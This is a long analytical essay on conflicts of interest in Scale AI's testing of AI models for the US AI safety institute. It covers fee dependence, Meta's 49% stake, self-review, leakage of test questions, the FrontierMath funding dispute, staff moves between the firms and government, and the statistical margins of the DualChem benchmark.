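The text of the post doesn't include the models' names, and their individual results are in a linked file. The post alone therefore doesn't show whether Scale tested models from Meta, which owns part of Scale, or from developers that buy Scale's training data. Scale tested more than 30 frontier models, so it would be surprising if none came from either group.

It would be better to include Meta's models and have someone without a stake in the results run or check that part of the test. Leaving them out would have spared Meta, Scale's largest shareholder, any risk of a bad score and given officials a less complete picture.

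The post recommends "independent assessments" to policymakers and procurement teams but mentions neither Meta's stake in Scale nor Scale's customers. A disclosure in the technical paper would help specialists, but a procurement official is more likely to read the post. One sentence saying who owns Scale and which of the tested developers buy its data would have shown readers which results to check more closely.

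### How small a tilt the scores could hide

If a tester had a reason to favor one developer and did so, whether anyone noticed would depend partly on how precise the scores are. Nothing suggests that Scale has done this.

DualChem's 600 questions are a sample of all the questions of this kind that Scale could have asked, and another 600 would give slightly different scores. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that. For a model at 50% on 600 questions:

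1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 600) ≈ 0.040

The margin is 4 percentage points either way, or 24 questions. The margin for the gap between two models' scores is larger, because both scores are uncertain. If both scores are near 50% and the samples are independent, that margin is √2 times as large, or about 5.7 points.

If a customer's model scores 52% and a rival's scores 50%, the gap is 12 questions. Nobody could tell from the scores alone whether the customer's model is better, it was lucky with the questions, or a grader was generous with 12 doubtful answers.

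This calculation overstates the margin of error for DualChem, because the models presumably answered the same 600 questions. A paired comparison uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If two models with about the same score differ on 120 questions, the margin for the gap is 1.96 × √120 / 600, or about 3.6 points. If they differ on only 60, it falls to about 2.5. Pairing narrows the margin without requiring more questions, but a two-point tilt would still fall within it.

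Without pairing, it would take about 4,800 questions, eight times as many as Scale used, to reduce the margin of error on a gap to two points. Even a perfectly precise score would not reveal bias by itself, because nobody knows in advance what gap an honest tester would have found.

Checking the answers works much better. Someone with the questions, the models' replies and the grading rules could regrade every answer and find the 12 generous decisions, however wide the sampling margin is. Regrading would not reveal whether Scale had picked questions that suited one model, so the checker should also see which questions Scale rejected and why. Outsiders can't do either check because the test is kept private. The institute is the obvious choice to do both, provided the agreement lets it see the material.

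The institute already publishes margins of error for some of its own work. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a chart of success rates with 95% confidence intervals. AI 800-3, another publication in the institute's news list, argues that evaluations are more statistically valid when evaluators adopt an explicit model for analyzing the results. Sehwag's summary of DualChem gives rounded percentages without margins of error.

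### Whether the government needed outside testers

Scale AI bases the case for its role on the premise that the government cannot do enough testing itself. In a May 2026 policy post, the company argued that evaluators "cannot wait for a crisis to begin building the tests".

The institute was clearly testing models regularly, so its record is better than this premise suggests. NIST had counted more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. If the institute did nearly all of them after signing its first agreements in August 2024, it averaged about two a month. Scale took about as long as that whole period to publish DualChem, though writing 600 expert questions is slower than running an existing test on another model.

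The institute's agreements also covered five developers that make many of the most capable American models, so it had access to many of the models a government would most want to test. It was also taking on new work for other agencies. Under a memorandum with the General Services Administration, it is to support the evaluation of AI that federal agencies buy.

NIST has been building other testing capacity. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported that NIST's AI Technology Evaluation would provide exclusive data for grading models in selected areas. This data sounds much like the held-out tests Scale wants to supply. If small developers can take part, the platform could offer some of what Scale promised them in 2025, without the commercial ties.

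The count of 40 evaluations comes from NIST, which did not list them or say how thorough they were. An evaluation could mean a few days with one benchmark or weeks of work by specialists. The institute also has a small budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News. At two evaluations a month, that is little more than $400,000 for each, even if the institute did nothing else. Scale is right that an agency of this size would struggle to cover every dangerous subject.

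The best argument for Scale's channel is still that the institute's agreements leave out small developers. Anyone can download a powerful open-weight model, so a small company can train one further in ways that weaken its safeguards. The institute cannot sign an agreement with every such company, but a private firm that charged for tests could expand as demand grew.

Two facts weaken the argument. The institute can test an open-weight model without its maker's consent, as it has done with several Chinese ones, so the need is mainly among small developers who keep their models closed. That need remained from 2025 to the end of 2026, and there is no public evidence that Scale's channel has served any of these developers.

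Meta, one of the largest developers, was also missing. In late June 2026 the White House was still urging it to submit its models for review, as Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*. Scale was badly placed to evaluate those models instead, since Meta owned nearly half of Scale.

Demand for private testers may soon grow. Six companies, including Meta, have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

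### How independent the institute is

Scale's ties to developers are less worrying if the institute can examine Scale's questions, repeat its tests and publish the findings. The institute's freedom to do this was in doubt from June 2026 onward.

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a separate process for testing what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified benchmark. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft reportedly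 called for 90 days.

The order does not require developers to take part, and it rules out using this process to create a mandatory license. NIST's director only has to be consulted, and the order gives private evaluators no role in the testing. The White House finished the framework by its August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

This makes the institute's backing less valuable to a private tester that wants to work on cybersecurity, because other agencies now lead that work. The change matters less for chemistry, which the order's benchmark does not cover. In October Reuters reported that the institute still had a part in the administration's testing framework after the order.

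The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary scheme will leave gaps if major developers decline to join, the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or the review is too short. Scale's channel has two of these weaknesses, since a developer can decline to use it or come too late for a thorough test.

About a week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the institute to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarized the Journal's story, which relied on unnamed sources. The institute was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the order had given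 a new group work that the institute was already doing.

During the pause, the institute still published assessments of two models from the Chinese company Z.ai, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. Even so, Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to ABC News.

By November the White House's influence was more direct. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An informal reporting line is harder to check than a formal one, because no published document shows who can change or delay a finding. The institute also lacked stable leadership. The administration had hired and fired one director within days in April, the replacement had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was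 filling in.

Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the institute's findings to please the technology industry. Others expect that being closer to the president will bring the institute more attention and perhaps more money. A White House official gave The Information a more practical reason, poor coordination with the Commerce Department. These accounts are compatible, because the institute could gain money and influence and still find it harder to publish something that embarrasses an American company.

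A public report on an American developer's model that included the bad results would be good evidence that the institute can still report candidly on American models. All four evaluations of named models in the institute's news list from April to August 2026 concern Chinese models. White House pressure may not be the main reason, since the first evaluation, on DeepSeek V4 Pro, predates the reported pause. The Congressional Research Service notes that the institute's original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing. The institute needs no agreement to test an open-weight model and publish the results.

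## Tracing the conflicts that come with training-data contracts

Outsiders cannot regrade DualChem, and the institute may not be free to criticize it in public. Judging how far to trust Scale's scores therefore requires examining its ties to the developers it tests. Scale earns money from them, helps build their models, and sells training material on subjects that it may also test in secret. People also move between Scale, the developers and the government. Each tie could distort results in a different way and would leave different evidence.

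None of these conflicts proves that Scale has favored anyone. When FedScoop first reported the agreement, it described no biased result, quoted no critic and did not mention conflicts. Scale's customers objected to its ties to Meta in June 2025, according to a Reuters report carried by Ada Derana's *Google, Scale AI’s largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025). They were worried that Meta would learn their plans, not that Scale's tests were unfair.

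### What one customer was worth

*Fee dependence* is the share of a tester's income that comes from one party it tests. Scale is a private company, so the available figures come from unnamed sources and leaked documents. According to Ada Derana, Google spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024 and planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. Scale's revenue in 2024 was $870 million. Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI Expects to More Than Double Sales to $2 Billion* (2025) gives the same revenue figure and adds that Scale was earning at a rate of $1.5 billion a year by the end of 2024.

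| Google's spending | Scale's revenue | Google's share |
|---|---|---|
| $150 million, 2024 | $870 million, 2024 | 17% |
| $200 million, planned for 2025 | $870 million, 2024 | 23% |
| $200 million, planned for 2025 | $1.5 billion, yearly rate at the end of 2024 | 13% |
| $200 million, planned for 2025 | $2 billion, expected for 2025 | 10% |

The 17% is the most reliable figure because both of its numbers describe the same completed year. The 23% compares planned spending for one year with income from the year before, which overstates Google's share because Scale expected its sales to more than double. The 10% depends on a forecast, and Scale's forecasts had been too high before. Scale told investors to expect more than $1 billion in 2024 and fell about $130 million short, according to documents seen by Weinberg and Huang (*Scale AI Missed Revenue and Profit Targets Ahead of Share Sale*).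 Google therefore probably supplied between a tenth and a sixth of Scale's income when Scale signed with the institute.

Financial auditors have rules for relying heavily on one client's fees. The international ethics code, as amended in IESBA's *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2021), sets a threshold of 15% of an audit firm's fees for clients of public interest, such as listed companies. If one of these clients exceeds it for two years running, the firm must consider having an outside accountant review its work before it gives an opinion. After five such years the firm must give up the audit, unless a regulator or professional body agrees that staying serves the public interest. For other clients the threshold is 30%, and it applies only after five years.

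*Summary of Prohibitions in the IESBA Code Applicable to Audits of PIEs* (2024), from IRBA, South Africa's audit regulator, shows that the 15% limit was still in the code in March 2024. British rules are stricter. For listed clients, an audit firm has to take further steps once the share passes 5%, according to ICAEW, a professional body for accountants.

The code does not bind Scale, but it offers a useful comparison. It counts everything a client pays, so Google's data purchases would count even if Google never paid for a test. Scale would have been over the 15% limit in 2024. In 2025, $200 million would have exceeded the limit only if Scale's revenue had been below $1.33 billion, less than the rate it had already reached. An audit firm with these accounts would probably have avoided an outside review under the international code but would have had to take further steps under the British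 one.

A limit on single clients also misses most of Scale's dependence, because the bulk of its revenue came from companies that make generative AI models. A tester that gets 10% of its income from each of six developers stays under the 15% limit but still gets 60% of its income from the industry it tests. It then has a reason to go easy on all of them, by writing a mild test or describing bad results gently. A ranking of the models would still look fair, because the leniency would apply to every developer.

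### What a small favor could earn

The following is an illustration with an invented probability. Suppose a good score on one of Scale's tests makes Google one percentage point more likely to keep a contract worth $200 million a year:

0.01 × $200 million = $2 million a year

The $2 million is expected revenue, and the profit would be smaller. Google's training-data buyers may also ignore Scale's tests, in which case the favor would earn nothing. But 12 generous decisions about doubtful answers would be enough to raise a DualChem score by two points, and $2 million is a lot to gain from so few decisions.

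Getting caught would cost Scale far more than the favor would earn. If exposure lost the company $1 billion a year in other contracts (also an invented figure), the favor would lose money on average once the chance of exposure passed one in 500. A company weighing only the money would not cheat as long as someone could check its work. Secret questions make exposure less likely, and so does a partner agency that has trouble publishing.

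Bias can also be unintentional. A grader who knows that a reply came from the company's best customer may give it the benefit of the doubt without noticing. A manager may ask for a second run when a customer's score looks oddly low but accept an oddly low score from anyone else. The auditors' code addresses one version of this problem by forbidding firms to reward a lead auditor for selling other services to the client. The equivalent question for Scale is whether anyone in its research lab, including employees who own shares, earns more when data sales go up.

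Scale also has a reason to grade harshly, because a developer whose model does badly in chemistry may want to buy chemistry data. The incentives to be harsh and lenient don't reliably cancel out, because Scale has more reason to be lenient with a large customer that might leave and more reason to be harsh with a small company that has never bought anything but could become a customer.

If Scale's dependence on customers' fees affected the scores, customers' models would do better on Scale's tests than on similar tests run by others, and the advantage would shrink after a customer left. Fortune (2025) reported that several customers, including OpenAI, moved to leave in the summer of 2025. A researcher could look for such a change in a benchmark that Scale ran both before and after that summer, such as Humanity's Last Exam. The comparison would need several models from each developer, since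 one new model can gain or lose a few points for reasons unrelated to contracts.

### Grading models that learned from the tester

*Self-review* means testing a product that the tester helped to make. Scale does this whenever it tests a model trained on its workers' answers and preferences. If, for example, Scale's instructions tell its chemists to prefer replies that list every step and end with a safety warning, customers' models will learn to answer that way. Scale graders who later follow similar instructions will score those models higher than equally correct models that answer differently.

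If the experts Scale hires share a mistaken belief, such as a false one about a chemical reaction, they may teach it to a model and later mark it correct, even if everyone acts honestly. Reviewing its own work also gives Scale a motive to be lenient, because its data looks bad when a customer's model fails in a subject Scale taught it.

One way to detect the problem is to have chemists from another firm grade the same replies. These scores are invented:

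| | Scale's graders | Another firm's graders |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on Scale's chemistry data | 60% | 56% |
| Model trained without it | 55% | 55% |

Scale's graders score the model trained on Scale's data four points higher than the second firm's graders do, but score the other model no higher. On a 600-question test, that is a net difference of 24 answers, which a third group of chemists could read one by one. Both firms grade the same replies, so luck with the questions does not explain the difference. The second firm should not have helped train either model, or the check would have the same flaw as the test.

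Google, Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI had all bought from Scale, so self-review might change little in a ranking of those five. But it would put developers who had never bought Scale's data at a disadvantage, including many of the small companies that the testing channel was meant to serve. To judge the size of that disadvantage, the institute would need to know which models used Scale's data, in which subjects and how recently, and only Scale and its customers have that information. The subject matters because labels on street photographs, for example, should have no effect on a chemistry score.

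Scale also learns a good deal about its customers' models through its data contracts. Customers often share proprietary data and prototype products with it, according to Ada Derana. A firm that has seen where an unreleased model struggles could write a test that avoids those weaknesses or one that targets them. Either choice would be hard to detect from the scores, but dated drafts of the test and a list of rejected questions would help reveal it.

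### Secret questions and training data on the same subject

*Leakage* happens when test questions, or close variants of them, end up in a model's training data. At a firm that sells both tests and training data, this could happen unintentionally. For example, a chemist might write a test question about purifying a compound, then write 50 training examples for a developer two months later. Even without copying the question, the chemist might use the same compound and the same trick out of habit. The institute should ask whether Scale uses separate groups of experts for the two jobs.

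Searching for overlap afterward would be a big job. Expert examples could cost up to $100 each in 2025, so the $200 million Google planned to spend would have bought at least two million if it had all gone to examples. Software can compare 600 questions with that many examples and find copied wording, but it is much worse at detecting the same idea in different words.

Leaked test questions could inflate a model's accuracy. They could also make it look more careful on a safety test, because a developer could train it to refuse those particular questions. The usual check is to write new questions of the same kind, keep them from Scale's data business, and see whether its customers' models do worse on them than on the old ones.

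Errors in the answer key can also help show whether a model was trained on it, much as mapmakers used to add invented streets to their maps to identify copies. A model that gives the key's peculiar wrong answer was probably trained on the key, since a model that worked the problem out would be unlikely to make the same mistake.

### FrontierMath, the nearest precedent

Three weeks before Scale announced its agreement, people in AI were arguing about a similar conflict of interest. In November 2024 the research organization Epoch AI had announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that it kept secret. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. The same day, Epoch released a new version of its paper, in which it thanked OpenAI for its support.

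The mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed confidentiality agreements and had been told not even to email about the problems. Many did not know that OpenAI was paying, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Meyer (2025) soon covered the dispute for Fortune in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*.

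Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reported in January 2025 that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI also had the solutions, except for 50 problems that Epoch was still finalizing, for which it would see only the questions. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement.

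An Epoch staff member replied in the comments under the LessWrong post that the secrecy was a mistake and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. The staff member added that OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train on the problems. Epoch committed to telling future contributors about funding and data access before they took part, and to making this information public.

The economist Paul Romer argued in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that withholding the solutions to 50 problems was useless if OpenAI had the questions, because it could pay mathematicians to solve them. He is right that this was a weak safeguard, though he offers no evidence that OpenAI did this. Epoch later did better with Tier 4, its set of the hardest problems, by withholding both the questions and the solutions for 20 of the 48 problems.

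Epoch could look for leakage because it had held some problems back, but the results show how hard leakage is to detect. OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in the main set. Its GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those and 42% of the other 53, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The gap may suggest leakage, but with so few problems held out, its 95% margin of error is about 15 points. The true gap could be 25 points, or the model could be slightly better at the held-out problems.

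On Tier 4, by contrast, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems OpenAI did not have, solving 55% of them compared with 25% of those it had. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reported the same pattern for the earlier GPT-5.2 Pro, with 50% and 18%. Leakage can't explain this pattern, so the held-out problems may have been easier. Epoch could test that by looking at how rival developers' models did on the two groups.

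DualChem would allow a somewhat sharper check. If the institute alone controlled a random half of the 600 questions, the margin of error on the gap between scores on the two halves would be about 8 points. That is precise enough to detect wholesale copying but too coarse to detect a chemist reusing ideas.

Differences between two testers' scores can also mislead. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* recounts that OpenAI reported its o3-mini model solved over 32% of FrontierMath with a programming tool, while Epoch measured 11%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used better supporting software, more computing power or a different selection of problems. If Scale's score differed that much from another tester's, that would be a reason to compare their methods before accusing anyone.

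Keeping FrontierMath's problems private also meant that fewer mathematicians were looking for errors in them. Epoch found errors in 42% of the benchmark, and in June 2026 it corrected 135 problems and removed 12 more, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Some of those errors had presumably been there since 2024. A private chemistry benchmark could easily have undetected errors for the same reason.

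Unlike Scale's customers, who paid for training data, OpenAI paid for FrontierMath itself and received most of the answers. There is no sign that any of Scale's customers has DualChem's questions. But Scale's customers paid far more than OpenAI did. A commenter on the LessWrong post estimated that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million, so Google's planned spending with Scale for 2025 was at least a hundred times as much. Epoch now discloses on the benchmark's page that OpenAI funded it and has exclusive access to part of it, but Scale's post on DualChem has no such notice.

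### People who changed employers

Staff moves may affect which firm gets an agreement, what the government asks of it and how closely anyone checks its work, but they are unlikely to change a model's score directly. Evidence of their influence would come from records of when someone began talking to a new employer, which decisions that person then made before leaving, and whether they promised in writing to stay out of matters involving that employer.

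Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, is the most prominent case. He was managing director of Scale from March 2021 to January 2025, according to the financial disclosure reproduced in ProPublica's *Michael Kratsios*. (A note in the disclosure says the job ended in January 2021, evidently an error for 2025.) Fortune (2024) reported that he was working on technology policy for Donald Trump's transition team in November 2024, while still at Scale.

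Kratsios took office in March 2025, a month after Scale announced its agreement, and Fenkell says the idea for the partnership dates from the institute's early days under President Biden. Kratsios is therefore unlikely to have arranged it from inside the government. It is unknown whether he worked on it at Scale.

The later overlap is more important. Kratsios left Scale with stock options worth between $1 million and $5 million and seven years to exercise them. In spring 2026 the commerce secretary asked him to help manage the institute, which was still Scale's partner. He very probably no longer held the options by then, because his *Public Financial Disclosure Report* (Kratsios, 2026) lists no Scale shares or options, only retirement and health accounts to which Scale no longer contributes. Government ethics officials certified the report.

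Neither disclosure says when Kratsios gave up the options. The date matters because Meta's purchase in June 2025 valued Scale at about twice its earlier $14 billion. By the time DualChem came out, his remaining ties to Scale were old colleagues and loyalties, which are weaker than money but can still make an official slow to criticize. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) lists the Scale job among Kratsios's industry affiliations.

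A second nominee for the same White House office had also worked at Scale. Trump picked Ethan Klein as the office's associate director for technology, according to ProPublica's *Ethan A. Klein*. Klein's ethics agreement, published by the U.S. Office of Government Ethics, lists Scale among the organizations Klein had already left.

Christina Knight moved from the institute to Scale. Before joining the institute, Knight had worked on AI policy for then Commerce Secretary Raimondo, according to Stanford Law School's *Christina Q. Knight*. The date of the move and any role Knight had in the agreement are not public. If Knight discussed a job with Scale while the institute was negotiating with the company, that would be the kind of conflict that the law on CRADAs requires agencies to address in their standards of conduct. If the job talks began after Knight left the institute, Scale would simply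 have hired someone who knew the field.

Two other people connect the organizations involved. Paul Christiano, a former senior technical adviser at the institute, joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, which made Humanity's Last Exam with Scale. In November 2024 he was advising Scale for $12 a year and xAI for $1 a year. Although the pay was nominal, someone who advises both a tester and a developer could pass information between them, even by accident.

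Moves like these are hard to avoid in a field with so few specialists. A rule against hiring anyone who had worked for a developer would leave the institute with few people who know how the models are built. It is more practical to publish the dates of these moves and keep people out of decisions about their recent employers.

### The case for Scale

Scale's conflicts and its skills both come from selling training data to AI developers, whose payments support the network of specialists, some with doctorates, that Scale can draw on for tests. Replacing Scale with another data company would not remove the problem, because Turing, Handshake and Mercor compete with it for much the same work. Even Epoch, which does not sell training data, took money from a developer to build FrontierMath.

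Scale's customers also compete with one another, which gives Scale a good reason not to favor any of them deliberately. If it favored Google, it would offend OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, all of which employ people who can tell when a score looks wrong.

Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, made a related argument, that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its score. Romer answered that a false lead can help a company even if the truth comes out later, because its rivals may have lost the market by then. That reply applies better to a developer competing for customers than to Scale, which needs those customers to trust it for years.

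Rivalry among customers does not protect developers who buy nothing from Scale. It also does not protect the public when all the customers want the same thing, such as a test that makes AI models look safe. DualChem counts in Scale's favor on this second point, because its main finding, that models often recognize a dual-use question and answer it anyway, is unflattering to the whole industry. However, Scale had fewer of those customers to lose by the time DualChem came out.

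Scale could also argue that its service was voluntary. A developer that distrusted Scale could decline to use it, and a large one could go to the institute directly. That protects developers, but officials who rely on the scores did not choose the tester. A developer with a choice may well pick the tester it expects to be lenient. The argument does not apply to DualChem, because Scale could test released models without asking anyone.

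## Reviewing the tester when its ownership changes: Meta's 49% stake

Any check of Scale's conflicts of interest that the institute made in February 2025 was out of date by June. On 12 June, Scale and Meta announced that Meta, already a customer, was buying 49% of Scale, and that Scale's founder was leaving to work on Meta's AI. A government body that relies on a private tester needs a way to respond to such changes, because its reasons for choosing the firm may no longer hold.

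### The terms of the deal

Meta's shares in Scale carry no voting rights. Reuters' *Meta finalizes $14.3 billion investment in Scale AI* (2025) reported a price of $14.3 billion, while Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reported around $15 billion in cash. Both relied on unnamed sources. In its financial report for the second quarter of 2025, Meta recorded the shares at $13.79 billion and indicated that this was only part of what it had paid.

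The best estimate of the total is $14.3 billion. At that price for 49%, the whole company was worth $29.2 billion, which fits the valuation of just over $29 billion that Scale announced. At $15 billion, it would have been worth $30.6 billion. Meta's note on the investment does not explain what the other half a billion dollars or so was for.

Much of the money seems to have gone to Scale's owners. Newcomer's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang in the Driver's Seat With Meta Deal*, written before the deal closed, described the payment as a dividend that let investors take out cash and keep some of the future gains. Axios reported that employees would also share in the proceeds, so some of the people who write or grade Scale's tests may have received money from Meta. A payment already made gives them less reason to please Meta than one that depends on future scores.

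Scale expected the deal to "substantially expand" its business with Meta, according to *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion* (O'Brien, 2025). Wang kept a seat on Scale's board while becoming Meta's first chief AI officer and the head of Meta Superintelligence Labs. He still leads the labs, according to Meta's company profile, *Alexandr Wang*.

Wang took roughly ten Scale employees with him to Meta, according to Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026). That is less than 1% of Scale's staff of about 1,500, but the head count does not show how many came from SEAL, Scale's testing lab. Even two or three people from the lab could know the questions and grading rules of its private tests. The institute would need the names of any who came from SEAL and a list of the tests they had seen, so that Scale could replace the questions in those tests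 before testing Meta's models.

### What shares without votes give an owner

Shareholders normally elect a company's board, which hires and fires the chief executive. Meta's shares carry no votes, so it cannot replace Scale's board. But it has a claim to about half of any profit Scale pays out, and about half the proceeds if someone buys the company.

Meta told investors that it does not have "significant influence" over Scale's operations. This is an accounting judgment that determines how Meta reports the value of its stake in Scale. Scale's testers could still be reluctant to publish a bad score for Meta, since employees can want to please an owner who has never given them an order.

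Meta's stake gives it a good reason not to interfere with the tests, because a scandal over rigged scores would make its shares in Scale less valuable. But that risk would not deter Meta much if a good score helped its main business. Meta's revenue averaged almost $16 billion a month in the quarter when it bought the stake, which is more than the stake cost.

Meta can also put pressure on Scale as a customer by threatening to buy less data. Scale told Forbes that its 2025 revenue was just under $1 billion. Meta would therefore exceed the 15% limit in the auditors' code if it spent $150 million a year with Scale, as Google did in 2024.

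It is not entirely clear who holds the votes. A person familiar with the terms told Newcomer that Meta would transfer its voting rights to Wang, who had not had voting control before. This fits Meta's description of its shares as non-voting, since Meta would have no votes either way. Wang would then have 49% of the votes and would need just over 1% more for a majority, which he very probably owns as a founder. As Meta's chief AI officer, he would in effect control Scale. However, the claim about the transfer comes from one unnamed person, who was describing a deal that had not yet closed.

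If nobody can vote Meta's shares, the other 51% carry all the votes, so another shareholder with 15% of the company would have 29% of the votes. In either case, the institute would have to read the shareholder agreement to learn who controls its tester.

### Favoring the owner and exposing its rivals

Suppose a restaurant chain buys 49% of a firm that inspects kitchens. The inspectors might go easy on the chain's restaurants or tell the chain what they saw in its competitors' kitchens. Locking up the inspection notes would protect the competitors' recipes, but it would not make the inspectors check the chain's kitchens more thoroughly.

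Scale could favor Meta by grading its models generously, or by choosing questions that suit them. It could also do so by grading Google's or OpenAI's models harshly, because a developer benefits when its rivals score badly. Leaving Meta's models out of a test therefore does not remove the conflict of interest.

Exposure is most serious in pre-deployment testing, the service Scale advertised in February 2025. A tester with early access can learn what an unreleased model does well, where its safeguards fail and roughly when it will come out, all of which a rival could use. DualChem probably covered only released models, in which case it carries much less of this risk, but the risk of favoritism still applies in full.

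Scale's competitors immediately raised the concern that its customers' secrets could be exposed to Meta. In an interview for *How Meta's $14 Billion Scale AI Investment Upended the AI Data Industry* (Perrigo, 2025), Garrett Lord, who runs the data company Handshake, compared the situation to letting a rival carmaker walk through your factory. Lord also said that demand for Handshake's services had "tripled overnight". Scale accused smaller competitors of spreading false claims to win business. They stood to gain, but the concern was reasonable because Scale handled its customers' training secrets and its founder now worked for one of those customers' rivals.

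### Scale's safeguards, one by one

*What Meta's Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors* (Lennon and Levinson, 2025), posted on Scale's blog six days after the announcement, described the company's safeguards. Jason Droege, the interim chief executive, added a promise about test results in an open letter. The table compares each measure with the two risks.

| Measure | Against exposing rivals | Against favoring Meta |
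|---|---|---|
| Separate operations | Useful | Weak |
| No Meta access to customers' data | Strong, if Scale enforces it | None |
| Recusal of directors | Partial | Partial |
| Security certifications | Useful | None |
| Promise of "unbiased leaderboards" | None | A goal without a method |

Scale promised not to merge its operations with Meta's or give Meta access to its internal systems. Droege also said that Meta had no "preferential access", according to Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (2025). Separate systems make leaks less likely but do little to prevent favoritism, because Scale's staff know that Meta owns 49% of the company and is an important customer.

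The promise to keep customers' confidential information from Meta is the most direct safeguard, and Scale says it isolates each customer's data. But Lennon and Levinson wrote about customers in general and did not mention evaluations. A developer that pays for a test is presumably a customer, so the promise should cover its unreleased model. It is less clear whether the promise covers secret questions written with the institute, which are not a customer's data. If Meta obtained those questions, it could train on them, which would raise its scores even if the grading were honest.

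Scale's conflict rules include recusal, so directors stay out of matters in which they have a competing interest. Godoy's *Meta’s US$14.8b Scale AI deal latest test of data partnerships* also cites two sources who said Wang's access to information would be restricted. Recusal works well when conflicts are rare, but Wang runs AI development at Meta, so he would have to leave the room whenever the board discussed a contract with a rival developer, a test of a rival's models or a test of Meta's own. He also already knew a great deal about Scale's customers because he had run the company until that month, though confidentiality rules forbid him to use that knowledge.

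Lennon and Levinson also pointed to Wang's fiduciary duty, his legal obligation as a director to act in Scale's interest rather than the government's or the public's. That duty would not clearly require him to support a test that was accurate but bad for Scale's business.

The certifications are the only measures on the list that outsiders check. SOC 2 is an auditor's report on how a company protects data, ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and FedRAMP is the US government's program for approving cloud services. They are good evidence that an intruder would have trouble getting in, but they don't cover whether a chemist graded 12 doubtful answers fairly.

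Only Droege addressed bias in test results. In his letter, he promised that Scale would remain "model-agnostic" and develop "unbiased leaderboards" showing every model's strengths and weaknesses, but he did not explain how. He could have promised, for example, that graders would not know which model had written an answer, or that someone outside the company would repeat the tests of Meta's models. SEAL may do some of this already, but customers and officials could not have known that from Scale's June 2025 statements. Scale wrote the safeguards for customers worried about their secrets, and they suit that purpose much better than a public testing role.

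### What the other developers did

The reports about Scale's customers are not equally solid. Only OpenAI publicly confirmed that it was leaving.

| Customer | June 2025 | Basis | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Planned to cut ties | Five unnamed sources | Not listed as a customer on Scale's website |
| OpenAI | Phasing out its work with Scale | Confirmed by a spokesperson | Not listed |
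| Microsoft | Looking to pull back | Press reports | Not known |
| xAI | Looking to pull back | Press reports | Not listed |

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at a conference in Paris that the company would keep working with Scale (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI*). Within days, a spokesperson said OpenAI was ending the relationship (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*). The spokesperson said OpenAI had begun winding down the work before Meta's purchase because it needed more specialized data, and that Scale had supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data. OpenAI's departure is therefore poor evidence of how developers judged the deal.

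Google is a better but less certain example. Ada Derana carried a report that Google had spoken to several of Scale's rivals that week. Google declined to comment when Perrigo asked, but its spokesperson pointed to that report, which suggests it is accurate.

By November 2025, however, Scale's finance chief, Dennis Cinelli, was saying that the company still worked with "all the major AI labs and tech companies", in a CNBC interview carried by Newsio (2025). He also said that the data business had grown every month since the deal. He would not discuss particular customers, and OpenAI, Google and xAI did not respond to CNBC's questions. His claim about the major labs may have been true if those three still bought a little from Scale or had returned as customers.

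The deal still appears to have cost Scale revenue. Scale had expected its sales to more than double in 2025, but they grew by about 15%. It had missed a forecast before, so the departures may not explain the whole shortfall. In July 2025 it also laid off 200 employees, about 14% of its staff.

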